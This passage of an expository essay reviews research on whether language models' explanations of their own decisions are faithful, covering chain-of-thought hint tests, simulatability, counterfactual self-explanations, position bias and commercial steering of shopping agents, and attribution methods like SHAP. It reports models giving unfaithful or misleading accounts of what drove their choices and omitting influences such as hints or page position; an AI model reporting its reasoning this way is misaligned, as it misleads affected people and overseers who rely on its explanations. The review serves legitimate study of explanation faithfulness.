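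Across the 11 models Mehta tested, 20.7% of answers mentioned the hint without prompting. When he then asked whether the model had noticed any hints, 99.4% of the replies were yes, and he concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But each reply is a new output, generated with the hint still in view and in response to a question about hints, so the model could have found the hint only at that point. The 99.4% figure shows that models can find a hint when asked about one, but it is little evidence of what happened while they were producing their original answers.

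Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change how often they reported hints. Instructing them in advance to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%. But under the same instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of the trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. A letting firm that ordered its model to disclose every influence on a decision might well get a full list each time, with some invented entries.

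### Does leaving out the hint make an explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that researchers have concluded too much from these tests. A model's calculations are spread over a huge number of components that operate at once, so any account in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. On their view, an account that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since what it includes can still be part of how the model reached its answer.

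They tested this on three small open models. The hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts unfaithful, much as in earlier work. They then applied two other tests to the failed texts. The first replaces the whole reasoning text with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing something, and the text passes. In many settings more than 20% of the failed texts passed, and in one setting 60% did. The second test makes the model unlearn a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. With one of the three models, at least half of the texts that they could test this way passed on every dataset.

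These results show that reasoning which omits the hint often affects the answer, but not that it identifies what drove the answer. In the example of the tenant's spelling, replacing the sentences about rent with three dots might well reverse the refusal. The reasoning would then pass the test, but the tenant would still think the refusal was about rent rather than her spelling.

Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is that if a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, some of its answers should mention the hint when it answers the same question many times. They generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ answers that followed the hint would also mention it. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, this chance approached 90% for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was a line of metadata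 or a pattern of black squares, increasing $k$ made hardly any difference.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one mention in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.13$ and $k = 16$, this comes to about 0.89, so a model that leaves out the hint 87% of the time can still score very well on this measure. The tenant will get only one explanation, and she cannot tell whether it is among the 13% that mention what mattered.

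Some of the disagreement is about what "faithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to be complete, and a hint that reverses the answer is surely a critical factor that a complete explanation would include. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness and faithfulness as separate. They don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove it unfaithful. Barez and colleagues reply that even if hint tests overstate the problem, any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still a dangerous risk. Evidence from inside the models partly supports both sides. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined five models and found that a model's reasoning often draws on the same internal concepts that drive its direct answer, but doesn't always state the important ones.

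### Do explanations help anyone predict the model?

Hint tests are designed to detect failures, and they can't find any when a model ignores the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more constructive approach, based on the idea that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help somebody predict what the model will do with a slightly different case.

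In their test, a model reads a short profile, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may be about to leave, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile and the answer, and has to guess what the first model will say about a similar profile that differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues call their measure normalized simulatability gain:

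$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

"Acc" is the share of correct guesses. Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, which gives an NSG of 33%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made the predictor right every time, and a negative NSG would mean they made it less accurate.

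The test covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of profiles and five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors. NSG ranged from 11% to about 37%, so the best explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictors' mistakes. This is good evidence that models' explanations carry some information about their decisions.

Mayne and colleagues also found that in 5–15% of cases, which they call highly misleading, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong guess. The smallest models had the highest rates, and the large commercial ones were around 7%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car carry on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car carry on and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active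 measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men, although its explanation implied that it would let the car carry on again.

Ethical dilemmas were the weakest area, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with nearly 43% for a diabetes dataset. When models estimated people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not, which suggests that the models were not simply covering up social bias. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put into words how they use the most relevant facts. Random variation also explains some of the failures, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that contradicts itself, but they estimate that it accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

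Mayne and colleagues then tested whether it matters that the model is explaining itself, by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of real self-knowledge, and they may be right, since the advantage appeared in all five model families. But the replacements gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of what the predictor learned was therefore how a capable language model tends to judge this sort of case. The tenant could get much the same help by showing her file to a different model and asking why a letting firm might refuse her.

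That has some value, but less than people expect from the phrase "the model's explanation". Her file also differs from the test profiles, which were short lists of facts with numbers sorted into bands. She sent bank statements, a reference and a letter, and Mayne and colleagues looked for the effect of the listed facts, not of spelling or tone. The predictors were also language models, which might get more or less information from an explanation than a refused applicant would.

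### Asking what would have changed the decision

The firm could instead ask its model for a counterfactual explanation. The advantage is that someone can check it by making the change it describes and running the model again.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten open models could explain their own classifications. Each model first classified a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its own verdict, and classified the edited version. The researchers counted how often the verdict changed.

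The results depended mostly on model size. Under the basic instructions, the smallest Llama model reversed its own verdict on film reviews 3% of the time, and the largest did so 82% of the time. The largest Qwen model reversed its verdict 94% of the time, both on reviews and on a task about whether one statement follows from another. Across all settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. These are older models, and the firm's model would probably be larger and newer than most of them.

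In one variation of the instructions, Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models first to list the words responsible for the verdict and then to change only those. The edits became smaller and generally matched more closely the passages that human readers had marked as important. For the largest Qwen model, however, the share of film reviews whose verdict changed fell from 94% to 83%. The explanations had become more plausible but less faithful. A firm that tried different prompts and kept the one whose explanations its customers liked best could easily end up with less faithful explanations without knowing it.

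Even an edit that changes the verdict may reveal less about the decision than it seems to. In one example from the study, a model turns a review calling a film dull, predictable and unengaging into one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The verdict changes, as it would for nearly any reader, but the edit doesn't show which of the three complaints mattered. If the firm's model listed a higher income, a guarantor and no missing month as changes that would together have got the tenant the flat, it would very likely be right, but she still wouldn't know which of them to work on. The tasks in the study also have answers that most people agree on, so a model can use general knowledge of what makes a review positive to work out what would change its verdict. People don't agree in the same way on how many missed payments are too many, and the firm's instruction to "accept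 or refuse" left the model to decide.

### What the tenant can do with the model's reasoning

Suppose the firm gives the tenant the model's half-page of reasoning along with the refusal. The reasoning describes her income as adequate, notes that her statements show a month with no rent payment, and concludes that she poses a risk of arrears. It does not mention her letter about the landlord's change of bank.

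The applicant can check some of the model's reasoning against her own papers. If the reasoning had included a claim that she didn't explain the gap, she could disprove it by pointing to the letter. The error would be worth reporting whether or not it caused the refusal, because a firm shouldn't decide on a false belief about an applicant. But correcting it might not change the result, since the model may have refused her for some other reason.

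The claim that the missing month led to the refusal is harder to use. It is a reasonable lead, and Mayne and colleagues' figures suggest she is probably better off having it. If she can easily get a signed confirmation from her old landlord, she should. Turning down a flat elsewhere or paying for a guarantor based on the claim would be less wise. Misleading explanations read like the others, so she can't tell whether this one is misleading.

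She can learn least from what the reasoning leaves out. If it does not mention her letter, that could mean that the model ignored the letter, or that it gave the letter some weight without writing this down. Her surname, her spelling or a remark by the firm's staff may also have played a part without being mentioned. A firm that answered a discrimination complaint by pointing out that the reasoning never mentions her surname would be relying on the kind of omission that researchers learned to distrust from the hint experiments.

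The firm could at least tell the tenant what it is giving her. She needs to know whether the model wrote the text before or after the verdict, and whether she has all of it or a summary. In an accurate covering note, the firm would describe the text as reasoning the model produced and add that nobody at the firm has checked whether it is why she was refused.

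## Why an agent chose one product over another

The man with the kettle might ask his agent why it bought brand A, and it might answer that brand A had better reviews and boils faster. This answer is newly generated text, like the paragraph explaining the tenant's refusal. The agent is also in a worse position to explain its choice than the letting firm's model, which had the tenant's whole file. Many influences on the kettle purchase came from outside the agent's model, and the agent has no information about some of them.

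### From the instruction to the purchase

The instruction is the easiest influence to report, because it is still in the text the model processes. The agent can quote "buy a good kettle" and add that it took "good" to mean well reviewed. If it also has the man's purchase history, the choice depends on how the model weighs his instruction against his past purchases. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that when people's written instructions and past choices pointed to different options, Claude Opus 4.5 was significantly more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. A man who asks for a good kettle but has always bought the cheapest could therefore get a different one from each model.

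The agent then writes a search query. "Best kettle" and "quiet kettle" bring up different products. The agent can report its query if its software keeps a log, but it can't say anything about the kettles the query missed.

A shop or search engine ranks the results an agent receives, usually without giving the reasons, which may include past sales or a seller's payment. *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in shops designed to steer them, notes that platform regulation requires disclosure of the main ranking parameters. The agent could learn the general rules from this disclosure, but not why a particular brand came ninth.

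The agent receives the tags and product text, either in a screenshot or as data, so it can mention brand A's "Sponsored" tag or five-year guarantee. This input doesn't show how much the seller paid for the tag, or whether the seller rewrote the description to appeal to agents.

Two influences on an agent's choice normally don't appear in the text. The first is a change of model, since the provider may replace the model overnight and the new version has no record of what the old one would have bought. The second is the random draw of each token, since the software passes on only the token it drew and discards the alternatives.

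A kettle's position on the page can affect the agent's choice without appearing in the explanation, even though the position is visible in the screenshot and the agent could in principle report it.

### Eight products in a grid

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much page layout affects an agent's choice. They built ACES, a mock online shop where they control everything on the page. Each page shows eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and is told to find a good product for someone who has given no particular requirements, which is almost exactly the kettle request. Before choosing, it has to explain its reasoning, including the factors that influenced its decision.

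The researchers took real Amazon listings in eight categories, from staplers to washing machines, and generated 500 random versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and put labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" on random products. Because the positions were random, differences in quality can't explain why one position did better than another. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the long reasoning some models write before answering.

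Allouah and colleagues analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard statistical tool for choices among several options. It gives product $j$ on page $i$ a score:

$$V_{ij} = \beta_{\text{pos}}^{\top}x_{ij} + \sum_{\text{tag}}\beta_{\text{tag}}\mathbf{1}\{\text{tag}_{ij}=1\} + \beta_{\text{price}}\ln(\text{price}_{ij}) + \beta_{\text{rating}}\,\text{rating}_{ij} + \beta_{\text{rev}}\ln(\text{reviews}_{ij}) + \theta_j$$

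Here $x_{ij}$ records the product's row and column, the second term adds the effect of any label, and $\theta_j$ stands for the product's general appeal. The $\beta$s are the weights that the researchers estimated from the agent's purchases. The probability of a purchase then has the same form as the softmax that turns a model's numbers into token probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{V_{ik}}}$$

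Suppose all eight products are identical. Everything except position then cancels out. For GPT-4.1, the top row adds 1.045 to a product's score and the first column adds 1.122, while the bottom-right corner is the baseline and adds nothing. Adding up $e^{V}$ over all eight positions gives about 23.4, so

$$P(\text{top left}) = \frac{e^{1.045+1.122}}{23.4} \approx 0.37 \qquad P(\text{bottom right}) = \frac{e^{0}}{23.4} \approx 0.04$$

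An agent that ignored position would choose each product 12.5% of the time. The same calculation gives quite different patterns for the other two models.

| Model | Top left | Bottom right | Most favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 4% | top row, first column (37%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 5% | top row, second column (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 12% | top row, third column (20%) |

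A seller therefore can't just aim for the top-left corner, which is slightly worse than average when the buyer's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.

Moving a product from the bottom row to the top also offset a 91% higher price for GPT-4.1. The model would be as likely to buy a kettle for £57 in the top row as the same kettle for £30 directly below. Product features affected its choices too, in sensible directions. An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to about 20%. So an agent that says it chose brand A for its reviews may well be citing a factor that mattered while omitting another, such as position, that mattered as much.

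Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. By the calculation above, the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose the top-left product fell from about 37.5% to 35%. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude Sonnet 4 either, although their standard errors suggest that its preference for the top row weakened somewhat. Adding that the user was price-sensitive had much more effect. GPT-4.1's response to price grew almost sixfold, and the advantage of the top row shrank by about 40%. This suggests that position matters most when the instruction leaves the criteria open, as the word "good" does.

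Position effects also persisted when the agents got a plain text list instead of a web page, so they don't come only from how models read images. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first product on the list had about 7.5 times the odds of being chosen that the last one had. Some of this effect may be a preference for the number 1, because the agent answered the text version with a product's number, and *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) notes that models favour particular option labels.

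Google replaced one of the models during the study. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had very slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release clearly favoured the top. One fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, though nothing about the watch had changed. The official release's preference for the top row also nearly doubled between early August and late September 2025, even though the model's name stayed the same. A seller who lost sales this way could study her own listing without finding the cause.

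### The reasons the agents gave

The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 picked the top-left product and then cited ratings in its explanation. Every agent on the web page had to explain its choice, but Allouah and colleagues don't report how often the explanations mentioned position. They analysed the stated reasons only in separate tests, where all eight products were identical except that one was cheaper or better rated, and only when the agent failed to pick that one.

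Such failures were fairly common. GPT-4.1 missed a 1% discount about 9% of the time and a 0.1-star advantage about 15% of the time, while the older GPT-4o missed the better-rated product in 72% of trials. In some explanations, the agent treated all the products as identical. In others, it identified the best product and then bought a different one without saying why. Sometimes it gave a reason for passing over the best product, such as that it preferred the "standard" price or that the lower price might be a display error.

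When eight listings are identical except that one is cheaper, a preference for the standard price can't fully explain an agent's purchase, even if the agent reports that preference sincerely and correctly. It may explain why the agent rejected the cheaper product, but only position or chance can have decided among the other seven. The agent is then much like the shoppers who chose one of four identical pairs of stockings and credited its quality.

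Counting how often agents mention an influence is not difficult. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a second language model reads the agent's reasoning and records whether it mentions price, ratings or a nudge planted by the researchers. Any mention of position would go under "other". Researchers could nearly settle the question by giving position its own category and running the check on ACES pages.

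Later work confirms the preference for early positions, but estimates of its size differ. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which tested mostly older models, found that agents disproportionately chose the first product they were shown, and almost always did so when the products came with images. Without images, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that responded to price, compared with 91% in ACES. For two models that hardly responded to price, it was worth more than 80%. According to the same study, averages can hide the effect. If an agent always picks the first of two products and the researchers shuffle the order, it will buy each product half the time and look impartial.

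For 2026 models, the closest evidence concerns pricing tricks. *CAVEAT* tested drip pricing, in which the search results show the price of a basic version and only the product page shows the price of the version the user needs. Overall, agents made the best purchase 83.3% of the time. However, GPT-5.6-Terra-low made a worse purchase in 35 of 60 attempts, and bought the drip-priced product every time. Newer models can evidently still be influenced by a shop's design, but whether they favour the top-left corner is unknown.

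### How well models report what they weighed

Position aside, a model might at least be able to tell the man which of the kettle's listed features mattered most. The findings of two studies on this seem to conflict.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models pairs of options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and named the attribute that had mattered most. From its choices on 400 problems, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute:

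$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is the number of levels by which A is better on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is that attribute's weight. The inferred driver of the choice is the attribute whose product $\beta_f d_f$ most supports the predicted option.

On 100 new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time. The attribute a model named as its reason matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. The models chose systematically but often explained their choices inaccurately.

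Part of the gap comes from the method. The formula predicts the wrong option about a fifth of the time, and an attribute named in support of the option the model chose will then hardly ever match. Close calls also count as failures. Freedman and Toni made a second comparison based on the option the model actually chose. The named attribute differed from the inferred driver 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, and 11% of the time in the clearest quarter. But a guesser who knew only which attributes favoured the chosen option would also match quite often, because usually only one or two do.

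The best evidence that the mismatches are real comes from 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, where Freedman and Toni deleted one or the other from the problem. The choice changed 59.2% of the time when they deleted the inferred driver, and 36.0% of the time when they deleted the named attribute. So the named attribute often mattered, but usually less than another one the model could have named.

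Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters with invented tastes. "Macbeth", for example, was always shopping for a flat, and had five randomly set weights for features such as size and ceiling height. The training examples showed his choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

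The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the preferences were random. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Without the training that instilled these preferences, the models scored 0.10 and −0.01. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This second round of training also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, though common sense could have helped with those.

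The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Plunkett and colleagues asked for a model's general weights, while Freedman and Toni asked what had decided a particular case. An agent could correctly report that it gives price the most weight and still be wrong to cite price as the reason for this purchase, if both kettles cost the same. The figures are also on different scales. With a correlation of 0.5, the reported weights account for only a quarter of the variation in the real ones, which is too little for a reliable explanation. The better figures came after special training that the man's agent has probably not had.

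Neither study tests the influence of position that ACES found, because both asked the models only about a list of features that did not include position. A model could get a perfect score in both studies without mentioning the top-left corner.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) repeated the exercise with invented characters on open models and tracked them during training. Early in training, the largest Qwen3 model already chose well, with the weights behind its choices correlating at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated with its actual weights at only 0.25. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. By the end of training, two smaller models' reports tended to point in the wrong direction. An agent that chooses products well may therefore explain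 its choices poorly.

Atkinson and colleagues also separate accuracy from what they call grounding, which requires the report to arise from the process it describes. Because people usually care about price, an agent may say that it does too, and be right by chance. To detect grounding, the researchers measured how far the same parts of a model's training drove both its choices and its reports. This measure averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method is better at distinguishing groups of models than individual ones. It also requires access to the model's internals, and it can't verify an agent's explanation of a single choice.

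### Commercial influence on the agent

Sellers and shops have an interest in all of these influences. The most visible is the "Sponsored" label. In ACES, it lowered a product's chance of selection by GPT-4.1 from 10% to 8.0% on the page and to 1.8% in the text-only version. The shop's own "Overall Pick" label raised the same product's chance to 19.9% on the page and 55.6% in the text-only version, so whoever assigns that label can shift many sales.

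Advertising can still help a product despite the penalty for "Sponsored", because an advertisement usually buys a better position as well. With the GPT-4.1 weights, a product that had a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have about a 20% chance in the top row, even with the label. An agent could then truthfully tell the man that it had marked brand A down for being sponsored, even though the payment had helped to sell him the kettle.

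Rewording a product's title can also change which product an agent buys. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the title of one product in each category without inventing any features. For a leather desk pad, the model suggested a shorter title with "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points. The gain was about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and too small to distinguish from chance with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the edits had no significant effect. If a new title does lead an agent to choose the pad, the agent may explain that it did so because the pad is non-slip and waterproof, which was also true under the old title.

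The question an assistant asks a customer can also influence which product is recommended. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asked the customer one question before a separate model recommended one of two products. The recommending model was not told which product had a sponsor. When Li instructed the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the recommending model chose the sponsored product in 70% of cases, up from 40% after a neutral question.

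Suppose kettle A boils faster, kettle B is quieter, and both hold 1.7 litres. An assistant that favours A asks a customer whether speed or capacity matters more to him. He cares most about quiet, but of those two he picks speed, so the assistant recommends A. It can explain that it followed his answer, and that explanation would be faithful but incomplete, because the question left out noise. Another model checked 20 of Li's recommendations of this kind and found them all consistent with what the customer had said.

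The simulation was small and artificial, and the effect appeared only when Li explicitly ordered the assistant to leave something out. No choices changed when the instructions only mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product. The simulation shows a way to influence a purchase, but it is not evidence that real shops do this.

Chatbots can also influence people's choices through conversation, which matters if the man approves purchases himself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book from a real catalogue. They picked sponsored books 61.2% of the time when a chatbot actively promoted them and 22.4% of the time when a search page placed them prominently. If something similar happened with the kettle, the man might give the chatbot's sales talk as his own reason for approving the purchase.

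### What the payment record shows

Agents that pay need shared rules for completing an order with a shop and a payment company. OpenAI announced one such set, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025, together with its checkout in ChatGPT. Under any such rules, a record of authorisation has to establish that the customer agreed to a payment and on what terms. In the kettle case, it would show that the man allowed purchases of up to £60 and that his agent ordered this kettle from this retailer for, say, £45. If he denied agreeing to any purchase, or if the retailer charged him £75, the record would probably settle the dispute.

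The record of the man's permission would not explain why the agent bought the brand A kettle, because the same permission would have covered brand B at £38. The narrower the permission, the more the record explains. If he had authorised one particular kettle at £45, his own instruction would be the main reason for the purchase, and the agent would have little left to explain.

A payment company could add the agent's stated reasons to the record and sign the whole record electronically. The signature would prove that the agent produced that explanation at that moment and that nobody altered it later, but the explanation could still be wrong. A list of the search results in the order the agent received them, with their labels and the model version, would be better evidence of what influenced the choice. The company could transfer £45 without any of this information.

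The payment record is even less useful to the sole trader than to the man. It covers his purchase from the large retailer, and brand B does not appear in it because she sold nothing.

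## Explaining a decision without relying on the model's own account

Instead of asking its model why it refused the tenant, the letting firm can measure how the output responds to changes in the input, examine the calculations inside the model, or rebuild the system so that the model no longer makes the decision. These methods avoid the weakness of a self-explanation but have other weaknesses, and most need something that only the firm or the model's provider has.

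### Dividing a score among the inputs

The best-known methods suit models that turn a fixed list of inputs into a number. Suppose for now that the firm uses a model like this to score applicants out of 100. The firm accepts anyone who scores at least 50, and the tenant scores 45.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which divides a score like this among the inputs:

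$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$$

Here $f(x)$ is the tenant's score, $\phi_0$ is the score to expect before knowing anything about her, and each $\phi_i$ is the amount, positive or negative, attributed to one input. The software finds these values by adding the inputs one at a time and recording how the expected score changes.

Suppose the expected score starts at 60 and only income and rent history matter. Adding her income first raises the score by 5 to 65, and adding her rent history then lowers it by 20 to 45. In the other order, rent history lowers it by 25 to 35, and income then raises it by 10 to 45. SHAP averages the two orders, so income gets +7.5 and rent history gets −22.5, and 60 + 7.5 − 22.5 = 45. Lloyd Shapley devised this averaging rule in game theory to divide a group's winnings among the players.

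An older method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. With SHAP, somebody has to decide what it means for an input to be unknown. Software often fills the gap with values from other applicants, so the result depends on which applicants the firm picks. A missing month looks bad compared with the average applicant but ordinary compared with others the firm refused. Under Lundberg and Lee's own definition, an applicant's postcode can get part of the blame even if the model never uses it, because the postcode gives some indication of her likely income.

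### When the methods disagree

With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so SHAP software usually tries only a sample. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and applicants. In their main example, the first explanation attributed a borrower's refusal to the size of her loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan, while the second attributed it to her savings, her current account and her credit history, although the model was highly confident in the refusal. This example is presumably striking, but the researchers found substantial changes in the top reasons across several datasets and types of model.

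Larger samples can make SHAP steadier, but they take more computing time. One of Hwang and colleagues' set-ups took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds per case. A firm that explained only its refusals could spend several times that long on each one.

Different explanation methods also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such contradictions. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey about conflicting explanations, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. A firm with conflicting explanations could send the tenant whichever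 looks best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair, among LIME's limits.

Even a stable SHAP value of −22.5 for rent history doesn't guarantee that a better rent history would have raised the tenant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for sufficiently flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at what would happen if an input changed. This is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to a simple scorecard, but the paper also reported failures in tests on eight standard datasets.

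A letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) shows how easily an explanation based on SHAP values can mislead someone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter to explain a loan refusal. It names the length of the loan as the biggest factor and advises the applicant to request a shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months. The paper rates the letter as fully faithful because its figures and rankings match the SHAP values. But a letter can match the SHAP values without accurately describing the model, and SHAP values alone don't justify the advice about 18 months. The lender could check that advice by rerunning the application with an 18-month loan.

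### Searching for the nearest acceptance

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a way for software to find counterfactual explanations. It searches for an altered application $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original application, $y'$ is the score it needs, and $d$ measures how far apart the two applications are. The number $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the score matters compared with staying close to the original. The software keeps increasing it until the altered application scores close enough to $y'$. Wachter and colleagues suggest this measure of distance:

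$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, reflects how much applicants typically differ on input $k$. Dividing by it puts pounds and months on a common scale.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the firm adds 20 points for each £1,000 of monthly income and 4 for each £1,000 of savings, and subtracts 15 for each month without rent. The tenant earns £2,400, has £3,000 saved and has one such month, so she scores 48 + 12 − 15 = 45. She could reach 50 with another £250 of income or another £1,250 of savings. If the typical deviations are £500 for income and £1,000 for savings, dividing each change by its deviation gives distances of 0.5 and 1.25. The software would report the change with the smaller distance, telling her that she would have got the flat with an income of £2,650.

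Without the missing month she would score 60, but the formula can't measure how far away that is. Most applicants have no missing month, so the median deviation is zero, and the formula divides by it. Somebody at the firm must choose a substitute. If they choose 1, the distance is 1 and the pay rise is still the nearest change, although she can prove she paid the rent far more easily than she can get a pay rise. Wachter and colleagues accept that the nearest change isn't always the most helpful, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering what each person can change.

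They also tried the search on a small network that predicted law students' grades. For black students, it produced counterfactuals in which the student was white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. They point out that a counterfactual that leaves an attribute unchanged doesn't show that the attribute had no effect. The tenant's surname may still have counted against her even if her counterfactual doesn't change it.

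The search has an advantage over asking a language model for the smallest change, because the software tests each candidate. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change a person's details to reverse their own prediction of that person's income. The changes worked 97% of the time when they could be any size, but only 36% when the models had to make them as small as possible.

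### When the input is free text

The tenant's actual file is a set of documents with no fixed list of inputs. The firm could attribute the decision to documents, sentences or single words, and would get a different explanation each time. Deleting a passage can also leave a text that nobody would write. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that a model may still label a text as positive or negative after every word expressing an opinion is removed.

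Distance is also hard to define. Kalyvas and colleagues measured it by the number of edits relative to the length of the text. By that measure, deleting "not" from "I would not let to her again" is a much smaller change than adding two sentences about the landlord's change of bank, even though the deletion reverses his opinion and the addition alters nothing that happened. Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim to find the smallest possible edit, since no search could cover every letter the tenant might have written.

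Random draws also cause a problem for SHAP. Its values add up to the score because the calculation adds each intermediate result once and subtracts it once. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that a language model can give two different results for the same part of a file, so the two no longer cancel. Storing the first result and using it both times corrects the sum, but the explanation then depends on a single draw for each combination of parts, so its figures can add up and still be unreliable.

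How well Shapley values work for language models depends partly on the kind of output. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory of them for open-ended text. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calls a version of them reliable for models that read financial text, but in its examples the output is a measure of risk, which the method can divide among the parts of the input. The firm could move closer to that case by applying the method to the probability of a refusal instead of the written verdict. In the *XAI-Units* (2025) benchmark, the two best of five methods on text were Shapley sampling and removing one part at a time, though Shapley sampling took about ten times as long.

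### Running the decision again with one change

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a definite question about a model more directly, by running the model many times. This can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

In the kettle case, the question might be whether the order of the list affected the purchase. The following numbers are invented. The agent's provider runs the man's request 200 times with kettle A first on the list and 200 times with it last, and changes nothing else. The agent chooses kettle A in 62% of the first set and 31% of the second, a difference of 31 percentage points. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

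$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}+\frac{0.31 \times 0.69}{200}} \approx 0.09$$

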